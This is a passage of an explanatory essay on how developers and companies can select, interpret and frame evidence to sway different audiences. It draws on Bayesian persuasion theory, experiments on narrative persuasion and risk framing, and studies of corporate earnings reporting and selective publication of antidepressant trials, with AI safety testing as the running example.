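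The publication makes both audiences more confident that the model is safe in both respects. The customer's belief rises from 3/8 to 3/4 and the regulator's from 1/8 to 1/4, so both become more favorable if approval requires safety in both respects. Danenberg shows that with two yes-or-no dimensions, evidence that the two go together is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can keep beliefs apart on both dimensions in the long run. The result also requires the audiences to have different priors. If they had the same prior, they would draw the same conclusions from any public report, and with private reports the earlier limits would apply to each yes-or-no question separately.

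### Audiences unaware of the selection

The limits fail more completely when an audience doesn't know how the developer chose its evidence. Suppose the prior is again 0.6 and the developer repeats the same test on every model until it has ten passes. It gives the regulator the whole record but shows the customer only the passes, and the customer assumes there were no other runs. An unsafe model needs about 33 runs on average to pass ten times. The regulator sees the failures and is almost sure the model is unsafe, while the customer is almost sure it is safe. Their beliefs differ by more than 0.9 for nearly every unsafe model. Those models make up about 40% of all models, which is more than twice the largest share that could show such a gap if both audiences understood the selection.

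The customer now assigns each model a probability close to 1 of being safe, although only 60% are. If the customer knew the developer's policy, that probability would stay at 0.6, because every model eventually gets ten passes.

### Disagreements that selection cannot explain

A single disagreement between audiences is weak evidence that either one reasoned badly. Arieli and Babichenko cite a 2021 result by Molavi that rational updating can account for any set of beliefs in a population at one time, unless some people are certain a claim is true and others are certain it is false. A customer who puts the probability that a system is safe at 0.99 and a regulator who puts it at 0.01 may both have reasoned correctly from the reports they received.

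Repeated extreme disagreements are harder to explain than a single one. If two audiences have at most an 18% chance of being at least 0.9 apart on each model, and the models' results are independent, the chance that they are that far apart on 10 of 20 models is at most about 0.1%.

A simpler check is whether one audience is more confident than the other on average. Neither should be, because both audiences' posteriors must average to the same prior. If customers' beliefs average 0.8 over many models and the regulator's average 0.6, selective reporting to rational audiences can't be the whole explanation. This check requires the audiences' actual probabilities, because their decisions also depend on their thresholds.

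Selection also can't explain a disagreement that persists once the audiences' beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's belief, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. By Aumann's theorem, their beliefs should then be equal. If they still differ, the audiences may have started from different priors, misunderstood how the developer reports, or accepted different interpretations of the same results.

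## Offering different interpretations of the same results

A developer that has shown every audience its full record can still influence them by how it interprets that record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this model persuasion. In their theory, an interpretation is a claim about how likely the results would have been if the product were safe and if it were not.

The audience starts with its own default interpretation. It adopts the sender's interpretation if that one fits the data at least as well, where fit is the probability that an interpretation gives to the data under the audience's prior. It then updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. The audience judges interpretations only by fit, so it doesn't discount one because a biased party proposed it after seeing the results.

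### "We fixed it after round two"

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. To adapt this to safety testing, suppose an AI model fails its first two rounds of tests and passes the next three, and a regulator wants to predict whether it will pass the sixth. Before testing began, the regulator considered every pass rate between 0 and 1 equally likely.

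Suppose a model fails the first two rounds of a test and passes the next three. If its pass rate has been constant, all five rounds count. The forecast probability of passing the next round, after s passes in n rounds, is (s + 1)/(n + 2), or 4/7 (57%). If the developer says it fixed the model after round two, only the last three rounds count, and the forecast rises to 4/5 (80%).

The developer's account also fits the record better. If the pass rate stayed constant, the chance of two failures followed by three passes, averaged over all possible rates, is 1/60, or 1.7%. If the fix gave the model a new and unrelated pass rate, the chance is 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3%, because a low rate before the fix and a high rate after it would make both runs likely. The regulator therefore adopts the developer's account, and would do so even if the developer had fixed nothing and the early failures were bad luck.

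Part of this advantage comes from hindsight, because the developer chose the date of the fix after seeing the results. The fit would be 2.5% for a fix after round one, 2.8% after round three and 1.7% after round four. A regulator that thought a fix equally likely at any of the four points would average the fits and get 3.8%. If it had also thought, before seeing the results, that there was a one in ten chance of a fix at all, its forecast would be 61%, much closer to 57% than to 80%.

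The regulator could also ask for the log of changes to the model. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, senders can only reinterpret existing data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) lets senders reveal additional variables too, and finds that an audience never returns to an account that this evidence has debunked. All false accounts eventually disappear if, for each false link that remains, some sender gains by disclosing the evidence against it. In the example, the developer holds the log and has no reason to disclose it, so the false account could survive.

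### How far an interpretation can move a belief

The better an interpretation fits, the less it can change the audience's mind. An interpretation under which the data were bound to occur has a perfect fit, but data that were bound to occur carry no information. Schwartzstein and Sunderam turn this into a limit on what the sender can achieve:

new belief ≤ prior / (probability of the data under the default interpretation)

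In the release example, models pass 66% of the time, so after a pass the developer can raise the regulator's belief that the model is safe to at most 0.6/0.66, or 0.91. It does this by claiming that every safe model passes and only 15% of unsafe ones do, when the true rates are 90% and 30%. The claim fits the results exactly as well as the true rates because both imply a 66% pass rate. With the true rates, the regulator's belief would be 0.82, which is below its approval threshold of 0.9. The claim therefore leads it to approve a model it would otherwise have refused, without any new evidence.

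A failure occurs only 34% of the time, and 0.6/0.34 is more than 1, so the formula sets no limit after a failure. An audience willing to consider any explanation could come to believe that failing proves the model safe. Real audiences would refuse to consider most such explanations, and the theory assumes, rather than predicts, which ones they will consider. But it implies that surprising results are the easiest to explain away. It also implies that a longer record can help the developer if much of it is open to interpretation, because a thousand ambiguous incident reports can be explained in more ways than ten.

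New data can expose a false interpretation, though slowly. Schwartzstein and Sunderam examine Jim Collins's bestselling business book *Good to Great*, which selected 11 companies that had beaten the stock market for 15 years and explained what had made them great. When the book came out in 2001, the claim that these companies had changed fit their returns eight times better than the claim that they had been lucky. After nearly 20 more years of returns, it fit 25% less well than the luck explanation.

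A developer that expects more data can protect itself by saying it is too early to draw conclusions. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a sender that must never contradict its earlier statements loses nothing by saying this until the audience has to decide.

### Tailoring the interpretation to each audience

Two audiences may need different interpretations to reach the same decision. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, a broker wants two investors, Pat and Oscar, to buy a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks 20% of such funds are good and Oscar thinks 40% are. Each will buy if he thinks this fund is at least 50% likely to be good. By default, Pat thinks 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns, while Oscar thinks 64% of both do, so he learns nothing from the returns.

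| Interpretation | Fit for Pat | Pat's belief if he adopts it | Fit for Oscar | Oscar's belief if he adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The investor's own default | 35% | 43% | 64% | 40% |
| All good funds and 19% of bad ones have high returns | 35% | 57% | 51% | 78% |
| All good funds and 40% of bad ones have high returns | 52% | 38% | 64% | 63% |

In private, the broker can tell Pat that 19% of bad funds have high returns and tell Oscar that 40% do, and both will buy. In public, no single figure persuades both to buy. Oscar rejects 19% because his default fits better. Pat accepts 40% but becomes less confident than before. Publishing both figures doesn't help either, because Pat will then choose 40%, which fits better than 19%.

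A public interpretation can even lose a sale. If Pat's prior were 25% instead of 20%, he would buy without persuasion. But the interpretation that persuades Oscar would lower Pat's belief to 45%, and he would not buy.

The broker has difficulty persuading both investors publicly because they differ in both their priors and their default interpretations. If they shared either one, and the broker could persuade each separately, a single public interpretation would persuade both. The customer and the regulator in the release example share the same priors and default interpretations, so the developer can make its claim about the 15% openly. Private interpretations become valuable when, for example, the regulator has seen many similar products fail and the customer has seen none.

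A person may also offer several interpretations of a result before anyone knows what it is. *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) gives the example of a politician who says before an election both that the vote will be fair and that it may be rigged. A supporter who expects the politician to win will believe the vote was fair after a victory and rigged after a defeat. Either way, the supporter becomes more confident that the politician is the rightful winner.

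A developer could use two interpretations of a safety test to persuade a customer to buy whether the model passes or fails. Suppose one employee calls the test reliable, while another warns that it counts cautious refusals as errors, so that 90% of safe models and 55% of unsafe ones fail. If the model passes, the first interpretation fits the result better, and a customer who thought the model had a 60% chance of being safe raises that estimate to 82%. If the model fails, the second fits better, and the customer raises the estimate to 71%. The customer buys if the estimate is at least 70%, so it buys in both cases. Under Bayes' rule, passing and failing could not both raise the estimate if the customer used the same interpretation for both results.

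Aina finds that the sender has the most freedom when the audience is undecided. With two possible states, two possible results and a prior of 0.5, the sender can produce any pair of beliefs. Conflicting stories can also divide audiences that start from different priors. A regulator that initially gave the model only a 0.1 probability of being safe would find the reliable-test story the better explanation of a failure. After seeing the same result and hearing the same two stories, the regulator's belief would fall to 0.02 and the customer's would rise to 0.71.

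### Critics and honest data

A critic with the opposite interest may not correct a developer's interpretation. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, the audience adopts whichever interpretation fits the data better, so competition pushes both sides toward interpretations that make the data look unsurprising. If the audience will consider any interpretation, it returns to the belief it held before seeing the data. In the example of the five test rounds, the regulator would forecast 50%, although the record supports 57%.

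A critic who insists on the true account does even worse. That account has a fit of only 1.7%, so the developer could lead a regulator open to any story to a forecast of 99%. A critic who cared only about the regulator's forecast could offer a false account that leads to the same beliefs as the truth but fits 29 times better. The developer could then push the forecast no higher than 76%. Scientists who feel obliged to say that some of the variation is probably noise are at a disadvantage here.

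Better data don't necessarily solve the problem. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) studies an honest sender who supplies data and a biased narrator who interprets them, and finds that full disclosure can backfire. The release example can show why. Suppose 60 of 100 models are safe, and an independent laboratory runs a perfect test that every safe model passes and every unsafe one fails. When a model fails, the developer tells the customer that the test penalizes caution, so safe models always fail it and unsafe ones fail only half the time. This explanation has a fit of 80%, against 40% for the truth, and raises the customer's belief that the model is safe to 0.75. The customer therefore buys all 100 models. If it gains 3 from each safe model and loses 7 from each unsafe one, it loses 100 overall and would have done better without the test.

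Now suppose the laboratory makes its test so strict that only 14 of the safe models pass. A failure then has a probability of 86%, so no interpretation of it can raise the customer's belief that the model is safe above 0.6/0.86, or 0.698. The customer buys only the 14 models that pass and gains 42. The example depends on a customer who will accept almost any interpretation that fits the results, but it suggests that an honest tester should consider how others will explain its results, as well as how accurate the results are.

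### Experiments on competing accounts

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested whether people behave this way. An adviser and an investor both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that it had changed its chief executive once, and that its success rate had been constant before the change and constant after it. The adviser sent the investor an account giving the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. The investor then estimated the new rate, and a closer estimate gave a better chance of a bonus. One-third of advisers gained from a high estimate, one-third from a low one and one-third from an accurate one. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

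When advisers knew the true process, those who wanted high estimates raised investors' estimates by 5.1 percentage points, compared with advisers who wanted accuracy, and those who wanted low estimates lowered them by 6.4 points. When advisers knew only what the investors knew, the shifts were 4.0 and 5.6 points. The second pair of shifts is more telling, because an adviser with no private information has nothing to reveal and a fully rational investor would ignore the message. However, all the shifts are modest compared with the investors' errors. Investors with a biased but informed adviser missed the true rate by about 15 points on average.

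Much as the theory predicts, advisers who overstated the new executive's success rate understated the old one's, which kept their accounts consistent with the record. In a further treatment, investors chose between a human adviser's account and a computer's. In the first round, the computer always gave the true process, but investors preferred the human's account 49% of the time, so they showed no clear preference for the computer's true account. Not every choice of the human's account was a mistake, because some advisers wanted accuracy.

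In later rounds, Barron and Fries kept the computer's estimate of the new rate fixed and varied only the supporting story. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account when the computer's story fit the record well. In another treatment, investors found a claim less convincing with a story that fit the record badly than with no story.

Barron and Fries also tested three ways of protecting investors from informed advisers: disclosing each adviser's incentives, asking investors to form their own view before hearing the adviser's, and preventing advisers from seeing the ten-year record. None of these made the average investor's estimate measurably more accurate. Disclosure did reduce the error caused by lies, from 9.3 points to 5.4. But about 30% of the accounts from biased advisers were true, and investors who knew of the bias may have distrusted those too.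 In 2025 Barron and Fries registered a follow-up experiment, *Narrative Persuasion 3*, to test disclosure and explicit warnings when advisers know no more than investors.

An AI chatbot can give every customer a private interpretation at little cost. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For the amount each person was investing, one fund was better whatever the index did. A chatbot told to promote the better fund raised the share who chose it by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice, and one told to promote the worse fund lowered it by 29.3 points. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. Human advisers without financial training, who earned a commission if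 they succeeded, had a smaller effect whichever fund they promoted. Unlike Barron and Fries's experiment, this one doesn't separate the effect of interpreting the facts from that of simply recommending a fund, but the size of the effects suggests that seeing the facts does little to protect people when the facts are hard to compare.

### The same numbers in different forms

A developer can also influence an audience by choosing how to express results, without explaining how they arose. Suppose an update reduces an AI model's harmful replies from 2 to 1 in every 10,000 conversations. The developer can tell customers that it has halved harmful replies, or tell investors that 99.99% of conversations are harmless. A critic can tell the public that the model still gives 100 harmful replies a day if it has a million daily conversations. All three statements are true, but "halved" omits how common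 harmful replies were to begin with, since it would also describe a fall from 40% to 20%.

Medical researchers have measured how much the presentation of a result affects people's decisions. *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk* (Malenka, Baron and colleagues, 1993) asked 470 patients to choose between two equally effective medicines, one described by its relative reduction in risk and the other by its absolute reduction. The relative description attracted 57% of patients, and the absolute description 15%. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), a review of such experiments, found that relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, although people understood the two formats about equally well.

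Experts respond to wording too. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) gave patients, physicians and business students the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offers better long-term survival but carries a risk of death during the operation. When the figures showed the share of patients who lived, 18% of respondents preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the figures showed the share who died. The wording affected physicians at least as much as patients.

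Whether a risk is expressed as a count or a percentage affects judgments even when the rate is identical. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A count seems to bring to mind actual violent people in a way that a percentage doesn't.

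Developers can also change the failure rate they report by choosing a different denominator. The model that gave usable synthesis steps in 4 of 50 attempts had a failure rate of 8%. If those attempts belonged to a set of 10,000 mostly harmless prompts, the developer could report failures on 0.04% of prompts. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. A customer whose staff ask ordinary questions might reasonably want the 0.04% figure, but a regulator worried about determined attackers needs the 57% figure. Developers can also choose which model to compare theirs with. If a model fails 3% of tests, its predecessor 6% and a competitor 1%, the developer can report that it halved the failure rate and leave out the competitor.

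Describing a risk in words instead of numbers can work against a developer by making the risk seem larger. European guidelines for medicines define a "common" side effect as one that affects 1% to 10% of users, and a "rare" one as affecting 0.01% to 0.1%. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told patients taking statins about a side effect in either words or numbers. Those who read that constipation was common put its likelihood at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who saw the number. For pancreatitis, a rare side effect, the averages were 18% and 2%. A developer that wants to reassure the public may therefore prefer to give the figure for a small risk and use a mild adjective for a larger one.

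The phrase "no evidence of harm" is likely to help the developer, because readers can easily mistake it for "evidence of no harm". A model that gives harmful replies 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving none in 20 tests. A model that gives them 1% of the time has about the same chance of giving none in 300. If either set of tests finds none, the developer can say "we found no evidence of harmful replies", although the 300 tests are much stronger evidence that such replies are rare.

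The same problem affects comparisons. Suppose access to an AI model doubles the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task, from 20% to 40%. A study with 20 novices in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference about 70% of the time, and the developer could then report that it found no significant evidence that the model helps. Researchers often misread a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Retire statistical significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) reported this error in about half of 791 articles across five journals. The developer could make the error much less likely by also reporting the number of novices and the range of effects compatible with the result.

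## How companies select and word their financial reports

Experiments show how people respond to a slanted account, but not how often real organizations give one. Financial reporting offers better evidence of this because the facts come out later. A listed company usually announces its results in a press release, which it can word much as it likes, and files its full accounts with a regulator days or weeks afterwards. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts. Over the following years, researchers can judge whether the press release was a good guide by looking at the company's earnings, any corrections to its figures and its share price. They can seldom check safety claims about rare failures in this way.

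Later results can show that a press release misled its readers, but not that managers intended to mislead them, since they may just have been too optimistic. Researchers therefore also examine whether managers make flattering choices more often when they stand to gain from them.

### Tone

Huang, Teoh and Zhang (*Tone Management*, 2014) studied 14,475 annual earnings announcements from 1997 to 2007. They measured the tone of each press release as the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by the total number of words. They then estimated how positive the release should have been, given the company's profits, size, risk, share returns and analysts' forecasts, among other things. They called the difference between the actual and estimated tone "abnormal positive tone". Its standard deviation is 0.68 percentage points, or about seven words in a release of 1,000.

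Companies tended to earn less in the years after abnormally positive releases, which suggests that managers weren't using upbeat wording to pass on good news that the figures didn't yet show. For each extra standard deviation of abnormal tone, earnings were lower by 0.20% of the company's assets one year later and by 0.41% three years later. The three-year figure is about a tenth of the median company's annual profit, which was 3.8% of its assets. The estimates for the second and third years are only weakly significant.

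Shares of companies in the top tenth for abnormal tone gained 0.59 percentage points more than those in the bottom tenth in the three days around the announcement, but then did worse by 2.1 points over the next 60 trading days and by 3.8 points over 120. The 120-day shortfall was more than six times the initial gain, so investors were probably not just correcting an overreaction to the wording. They also seem to have missed bad news about the business itself. Huang and colleagues did not separate small investors from professionals, but any professional who saw through the wording could have profited by selling early, and too few did so to keep the price down.

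Abnormal tone was linked to events that gave managers a reason to make the company look good, which is evidence of intent. For each extra standard deviation of abnormal tone, the odds that a company had just met or beaten analysts' forecasts were 7% higher. The odds of a large share issue in the following year were 9% higher, those of a large acquisition 10% higher, and those of having to restate earnings within two years because of irregularities 11% higher. When a chief executive received a large grant of stock options, the tone was abnormally negative instead. Executives benefit from a low share price on the day of the grant because it often sets the price they later pay for the shares.

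Managers who are sincerely over-optimistic about their company may also be keener to expand it, which could explain much of the first group of results. Over-optimism can't easily explain gloomy wording around option grants. But when Huang and colleagues included all the incentives in one regression, option grants were the only incentive whose link with tone was no longer statistically significant.

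The measure is also crude. The company characteristics explain only about 4% of the variation in tone, so "abnormal" tone includes nearly all the differences in tone between press releases. A company's abnormal tone in one year barely predicts its tone in the next, so it doesn't just reflect house style. With two other word lists, the results were mostly in the same direction, but several were no longer significant.

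Positive wording can also be informative. Two earlier teams (Davis, Piger and Sedor; Demers and Vega) found that optimistic quarterly releases came before better results. They measured overall tone or changes in it, which partly reflect how well the company is doing. Huang and colleagues similarly found that the part of the tone that a company's figures justified predicted higher earnings the following year.

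Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published the main word list used in this study in 2011, after the last press release in the sample, so none of the managers could have written with it in mind. Later managers could have, and *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang, 2023) found that after the list appeared, companies whose filings attracted many automated downloads cut back on its negative words. An investor's software might then detect an improvement in tone that a human reader wouldn't notice.

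Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that language models had produced or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by late 2024. If these models default to an upbeat tone, an upbeat release may reveal less about what managers intended.

### Last year's figure

A company can also make its results look better by choosing what to compare them with. Suppose it earned 90 this year and reported 100 last year, including a gain of 20 from selling a factory. If it mentions the gain, it can subtract it from last year's figure, compare 90 with 80 and announce growth. Now suppose it reported 80 last year, after a loss of 20 on the factory. If it doesn't mention the loss, it can again compare 90 with 80, even though earnings from its ordinary business fell from 100 to 90.

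Schrand and Walther (2000), in *Strategic Benchmarks in Earnings Announcements*, found that managers were more likely to point out a gain on property or equipment in the previous year's results than a loss, especially when doing so prevented a negative earnings surprise. This is better evidence of intent than tone is, because a manager who only wanted to give readers a fair comparison would point out both. However, Schrand and Walther found no sign that managers exploited the resulting mispricing before the full statements came out.

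The company had already reported the missing loss a year earlier. Schrand and Walther suggest that managers expect investors to forget it, and they found some evidence that investors use whichever comparison the company provides. In a controlled experiment, Krische (2005, *Investors' evaluations of strategic prior-period benchmark disclosures in earnings announcements*) confirmed that a clear description of last year's one-off gain or loss changes how investors use last year's earnings. A reminder can therefore affect their judgment even when it contains no new information.

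### Custom earnings measures

US companies must calculate their official earnings under generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. Many also publish a custom figure, known as non-GAAP earnings, that leaves out items management considers unusual or unrelated to the main business. *Adjusted Earnings Don't Fool Investors*, an article from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, cites a 2024 report that 80% of the companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average did this. On average, their custom earnings were 31% higher than their official earnings.

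The higher figure doesn't prove that managers want to mislead anyone. Most one-off items are losses, such as the cost of closing a factory. Leaving them out gives a better idea of future profits and also makes the company look better, so honest and opportunistic managers would both do it. *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Information in the Presence of Transitory Gains* (Curtis, McVay and Whipple, 2014) instead examines one-off gains, which an honest manager would still separate from ordinary earnings but an opportunistic one would leave in.

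Therma-Wave, a maker of measuring equipment, announced a profit of 7 cents per share in July 2005. The company explained at the start of its press release that this included a gain of about 23 cents from selling a product line, so readers could see that the rest of the business had lost 16 cents. Louisiana-Pacific, a building materials company, announced a profit of 9 cents per share in October 2006 but did not give a figure excluding its one-off gain until the bottom of the announcement's third page.

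Curtis and colleagues read the announcements for 1,920 company-quarters with such gains between 2004 and 2009. They counted an announcement as informative if it mentioned the gain within ten sentences of the official figure and gave either the gain per share or earnings per share without the gain. Only 47% met this standard. *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Following Regulation G* found a similar pattern for gains from legal settlements and insurance payments. Although 88.5% of managers mentioned the gain, only 34% gave earnings per share without it.

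These choices affected share prices. After an informative announcement, investors gave the gain no significant weight, which is reasonable for income that won't recur. After an opaque one, larger gains led to higher prices, which fell back when the company filed its full accounts, typically about two weeks later. Yet 84% of the opaque announcements stated the gain in dollars, so a diligent reader could have worked out its effect per share. Curtis and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that inexperienced investors find such calculations hardest. But opaque announcements seem to have affected professional analysts too, because the earnings figures they used then included more of the gain.

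To learn about motives, Curtis and colleagues looked at 202 cases in which a company had a gain and a one-off loss of similar size within a year of each other.

| | Separated the loss from ordinary earnings | Did not separate the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated the gain | 38% | 10% |
| Did not separate the gain | 28% | 25% |

The largest group separated both the gain and the loss, as a manager trying to inform investors would. A quarter separated neither, which suggests a general policy against custom figures rather than an attempt to mislead. The 28% that separated only the loss look opportunistic. Some of these companies may just have been inconsistent, but inconsistency alone should have led about as many to separate only the gain, and only 10% did.

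Pressure to meet forecasts doesn't explain which companies were opaque. Including the gain would have let the company meet an analysts' forecast it otherwise missed in 26% of the opaque announcements and 28% of the informative ones. Opaque announcements tended to come from weaker businesses, with average operating earnings of 31 cents per share, compared with 41 cents for informative announcements. Curtis and colleagues speculate that these weaker companies had more reason to emphasize the higher official figure.

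Forecasts matter more when managers decide which expenses to exclude. Doyle, Jennings and Soliman (2013), in *Do managers define non-GAAP earnings to meet or beat analyst forecasts?*, found evidence that managers define custom earnings opportunistically to reach analysts' forecasts, even after allowing for other methods, such as using optimistic accounting estimates in the official figures. Managers excluded more expenses when they had less room for such estimates, which suggests that they treat the two methods as substitutes. Investors reacted less to a positive surprise when it came with exclusions, so they understood at least part of what was happening.

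Investors can judge earnings even better when the excluded cost is familiar. Texas McCombs describes a study by John McInnis and Laura Griffin of more than 70,000 quarterly announcements from 2003 to 2021. Many of the companies excluded the cost of paying staff in shares from their custom earnings. An unexpected rise in this cost lowered short-term share returns by 1 to 2 percentage points, whether or not the company had excluded it. McInnis concludes that most custom reporting is informative and that companies are wrong to expect a higher valuation from excluding such costs.

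The different results for one-off gains and share-based pay may reflect how much practice investors get with each. Share-based pay appears every quarter and can be very large ($23 billion at Google's parent company in 2024), while a one-off gain may appear once, halfway down a press release. McVay, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Toynbee (2024), in *Experience with Non-GAAP Earnings and Investors' Pricing of Exclusions*, found that investors priced exclusions better when managers or analysts had published custom figures for the company more often over the previous eight quarters. The prominence of figures also matters. Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh (2018), in *Headline Salience, Managerial Opportunism, and Over- and Underreactions to Earnings*, found evidence that investors react more strongly to earnings news when the press-release headline contains more numbers.

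Investors may need that experience more than they used to. In *A Decade Later*, Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared custom earnings up to 2023 with those from 2003 to 2012. In the recent period, 89% of managers' custom figures left out at least one recurring cost, and the amounts left out had grown sharply. The largest exclusions used to be mainly irregular items such as legal settlements, but now include share-based pay and the gradual write-off of acquired assets. The link between excluded items and future performance became more than twice as strong, so an investor who ignores them makes a bigger mistake than before. Custom earnings are still useful because they persist into later years 4 to 9 times as strongly as the items left out.

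Professional analysts may also have become a weaker check. They publish their own custom figures, and in the earlier period the costs they excluded had little connection with future performance. Ashby and colleagues found that this is no longer true. However, cases in which only managers published a custom figure, which tend to involve the worst exclusions, fell from 13.6% of the total to 5.4%.

Some of the older evidence on how investors use custom earnings needs reinterpreting. Many researchers concluded that investors find custom earnings more informative than official ones. *Do we really know what we think we know about investors’ reliance* (2025) points out that the two figures and the exclusions are linked exactly. If C is custom earnings, G is official earnings and X is the excluded costs, then G = C − X. A regression that explains share returns by C and G can therefore be rewritten:

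aC + bG = (a + b)C − bX

The coefficient b measures how strongly investors react to the excluded costs when custom earnings stay the same. A small b means investors give those costs little weight, but official earnings may still be informative to them.

### Hard-to-read reports

Companies may also use difficult prose to hide bad news. In *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, Feng Li (2008) measured difficulty partly with the Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs. The index adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with three or more syllables, then multiplies the total by 0.4. A report with 25-word sentences and 20% long words scores 18. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the results, companies with lower earnings had less readable annual reports, and profitable companies with more readable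 reports had longer-lasting profits. Li concluded that managers were trying to obscure poor performance.

However, a company in trouble often has more to explain, such as closures, new loans and lawsuits, and a complicated business may need a complicated report even in a good year. The Fog index also counts "company" and "management" as difficult words. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, used conference calls to separate necessary complexity from obfuscation. If analysts discussing the same business also use complex language, the subject probably requires it. This kind of complexity was associated with smaller differences in what investors knew, while the remaining complexity in managers' speech was associated with larger ones. A readability score alone therefore can't distinguish difficult language that informs from difficult language that obscures.

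Professional readers can partly make up for a report that is hard to read. Huang and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lehavy, Li and Merkley, which found that companies with less readable annual reports attract more analysts, and that these analysts' reports are more informative. This helps investors who read analysts' work, but may put others at a greater disadvantage.

A company can also make some parts of a report easier to read than others. The American Accounting Association describes an experiment by Hun-Tong Tan, Elaine Ying Wang and Bo Zhou in which people evaluated two similar fictional companies from their press releases. Participants tended to underrate the company with better results over the past year. The researchers explain that the passage comparing earnings with the company's earlier guidance had more influence than the passage on the actual trend because it was easier to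 read.

### Delayed bad news

Outsiders can't easily observe how long a manager has known something, so S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki (2009) looked for indirect evidence in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*. Suppose managers release good news as it arrives, in four parts that each raise the share price by 1%, but save up bad news of the same total size until they can no longer hide it. The price then rises by 1% four times but falls by 4% at once. Delay should therefore make price falls after bad announcements larger than price rises after good ones. Kothari and colleagues found this pattern for dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

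The pattern has other possible causes. Companies are reluctant to cut dividends, so a cut may signal a much bigger change in a company's prospects than an increase does. Managers may also need longer to confirm a loss before they announce it. And fear of lawsuits gives them a reason to disclose bad news early.

But slow checking can't explain why the timing changes with managers' incentives. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that companies strategically release bad news before granting stock options, when a low share price benefits executives. Companies may also choose a time when few people are paying attention. *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) found that bad earnings news tended to come out after trading hours, on days when many other companies were reporting, and with less advance notice.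 Delaying bad news harms anyone who buys shares before it comes out, including professionals, while releasing it when few people are paying attention matters most to investors who don't follow the company closely.

### Choosing who asks the questions

After announcing results, managers usually hold a conference call with analysts and decide whose questions to take. *Casting Conference Calls* (Lauren Cohen, Dong Lou and Christopher Malloy, 2020) compared companies by how much they favored analysts who had rated their shares positively. Companies that favored these analysts more later had more disappointing earnings, more restatements and lower share returns. They were also more likely to have barely met forecasts or to be about to issue shares.

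Companies that favored friendly analysts on their calls went on to do worse. An innocent reason for taking more questions from those analysts, such as their following the company more closely, wouldn't explain that. The practice let skeptical analysts join the call but kept everyone else from hearing their questions and the companies' answers.

Managers have less control over their answers on an earnings call than over a written statement. Huang and colleagues cite Frankel, Mayew and Sun (2010), who found no difference in tone between the calls of companies that missed a forecast by a penny and those that just met or beat it. Huang and colleagues did find a difference in press releases, and suggest that spontaneous conversation is harder to manage. They also cite Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), who found that signs of deception in executives' answers predicted accounting manipulation better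 than a standard model based on the accounts. Listeners can therefore learn something by comparing the call with the press release. Tabatabaei made this comparison in *Mixed Messages* and found that when the two differed in tone, share prices continued to drift after the announcement, which suggests that investors were slow to interpret the mismatch.

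## Evidence that organizations report the same facts differently to different audiences

To find out whether an organization reports the same facts differently to different audiences, researchers need two accounts written for different readers, preferably including one that the organization had to complete in full. Studies of press releases compare what a company announced with what happened later, so they don't show whether it told anyone else something different. Paired accounts exist for new medicines and for power companies' emissions. Where an organization publishes only one figure, researchers can still examine which of two audiences with opposing interests the figure favors.

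### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in journals

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must specify the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance, and later submit the results and the raw data. Doctors rely on medical journals, which may never receive the results of a disappointing trial.

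*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the published journal articles. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Journal article agrees | Journal article presents the trial as positive | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
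| Positive | 38 | 37 | (same as agreeing) | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) presented as positive. The FDA considered 38 of all 74 trials (51%) positive. Unpublished trials explain about half of this difference. The FDA considered 37 of the 51 published trials positive, so omitting the unpublished ones raised the share from 51% to 73%. The 11 articles that presented a questionable or negative trial as positive raised it to 94%.

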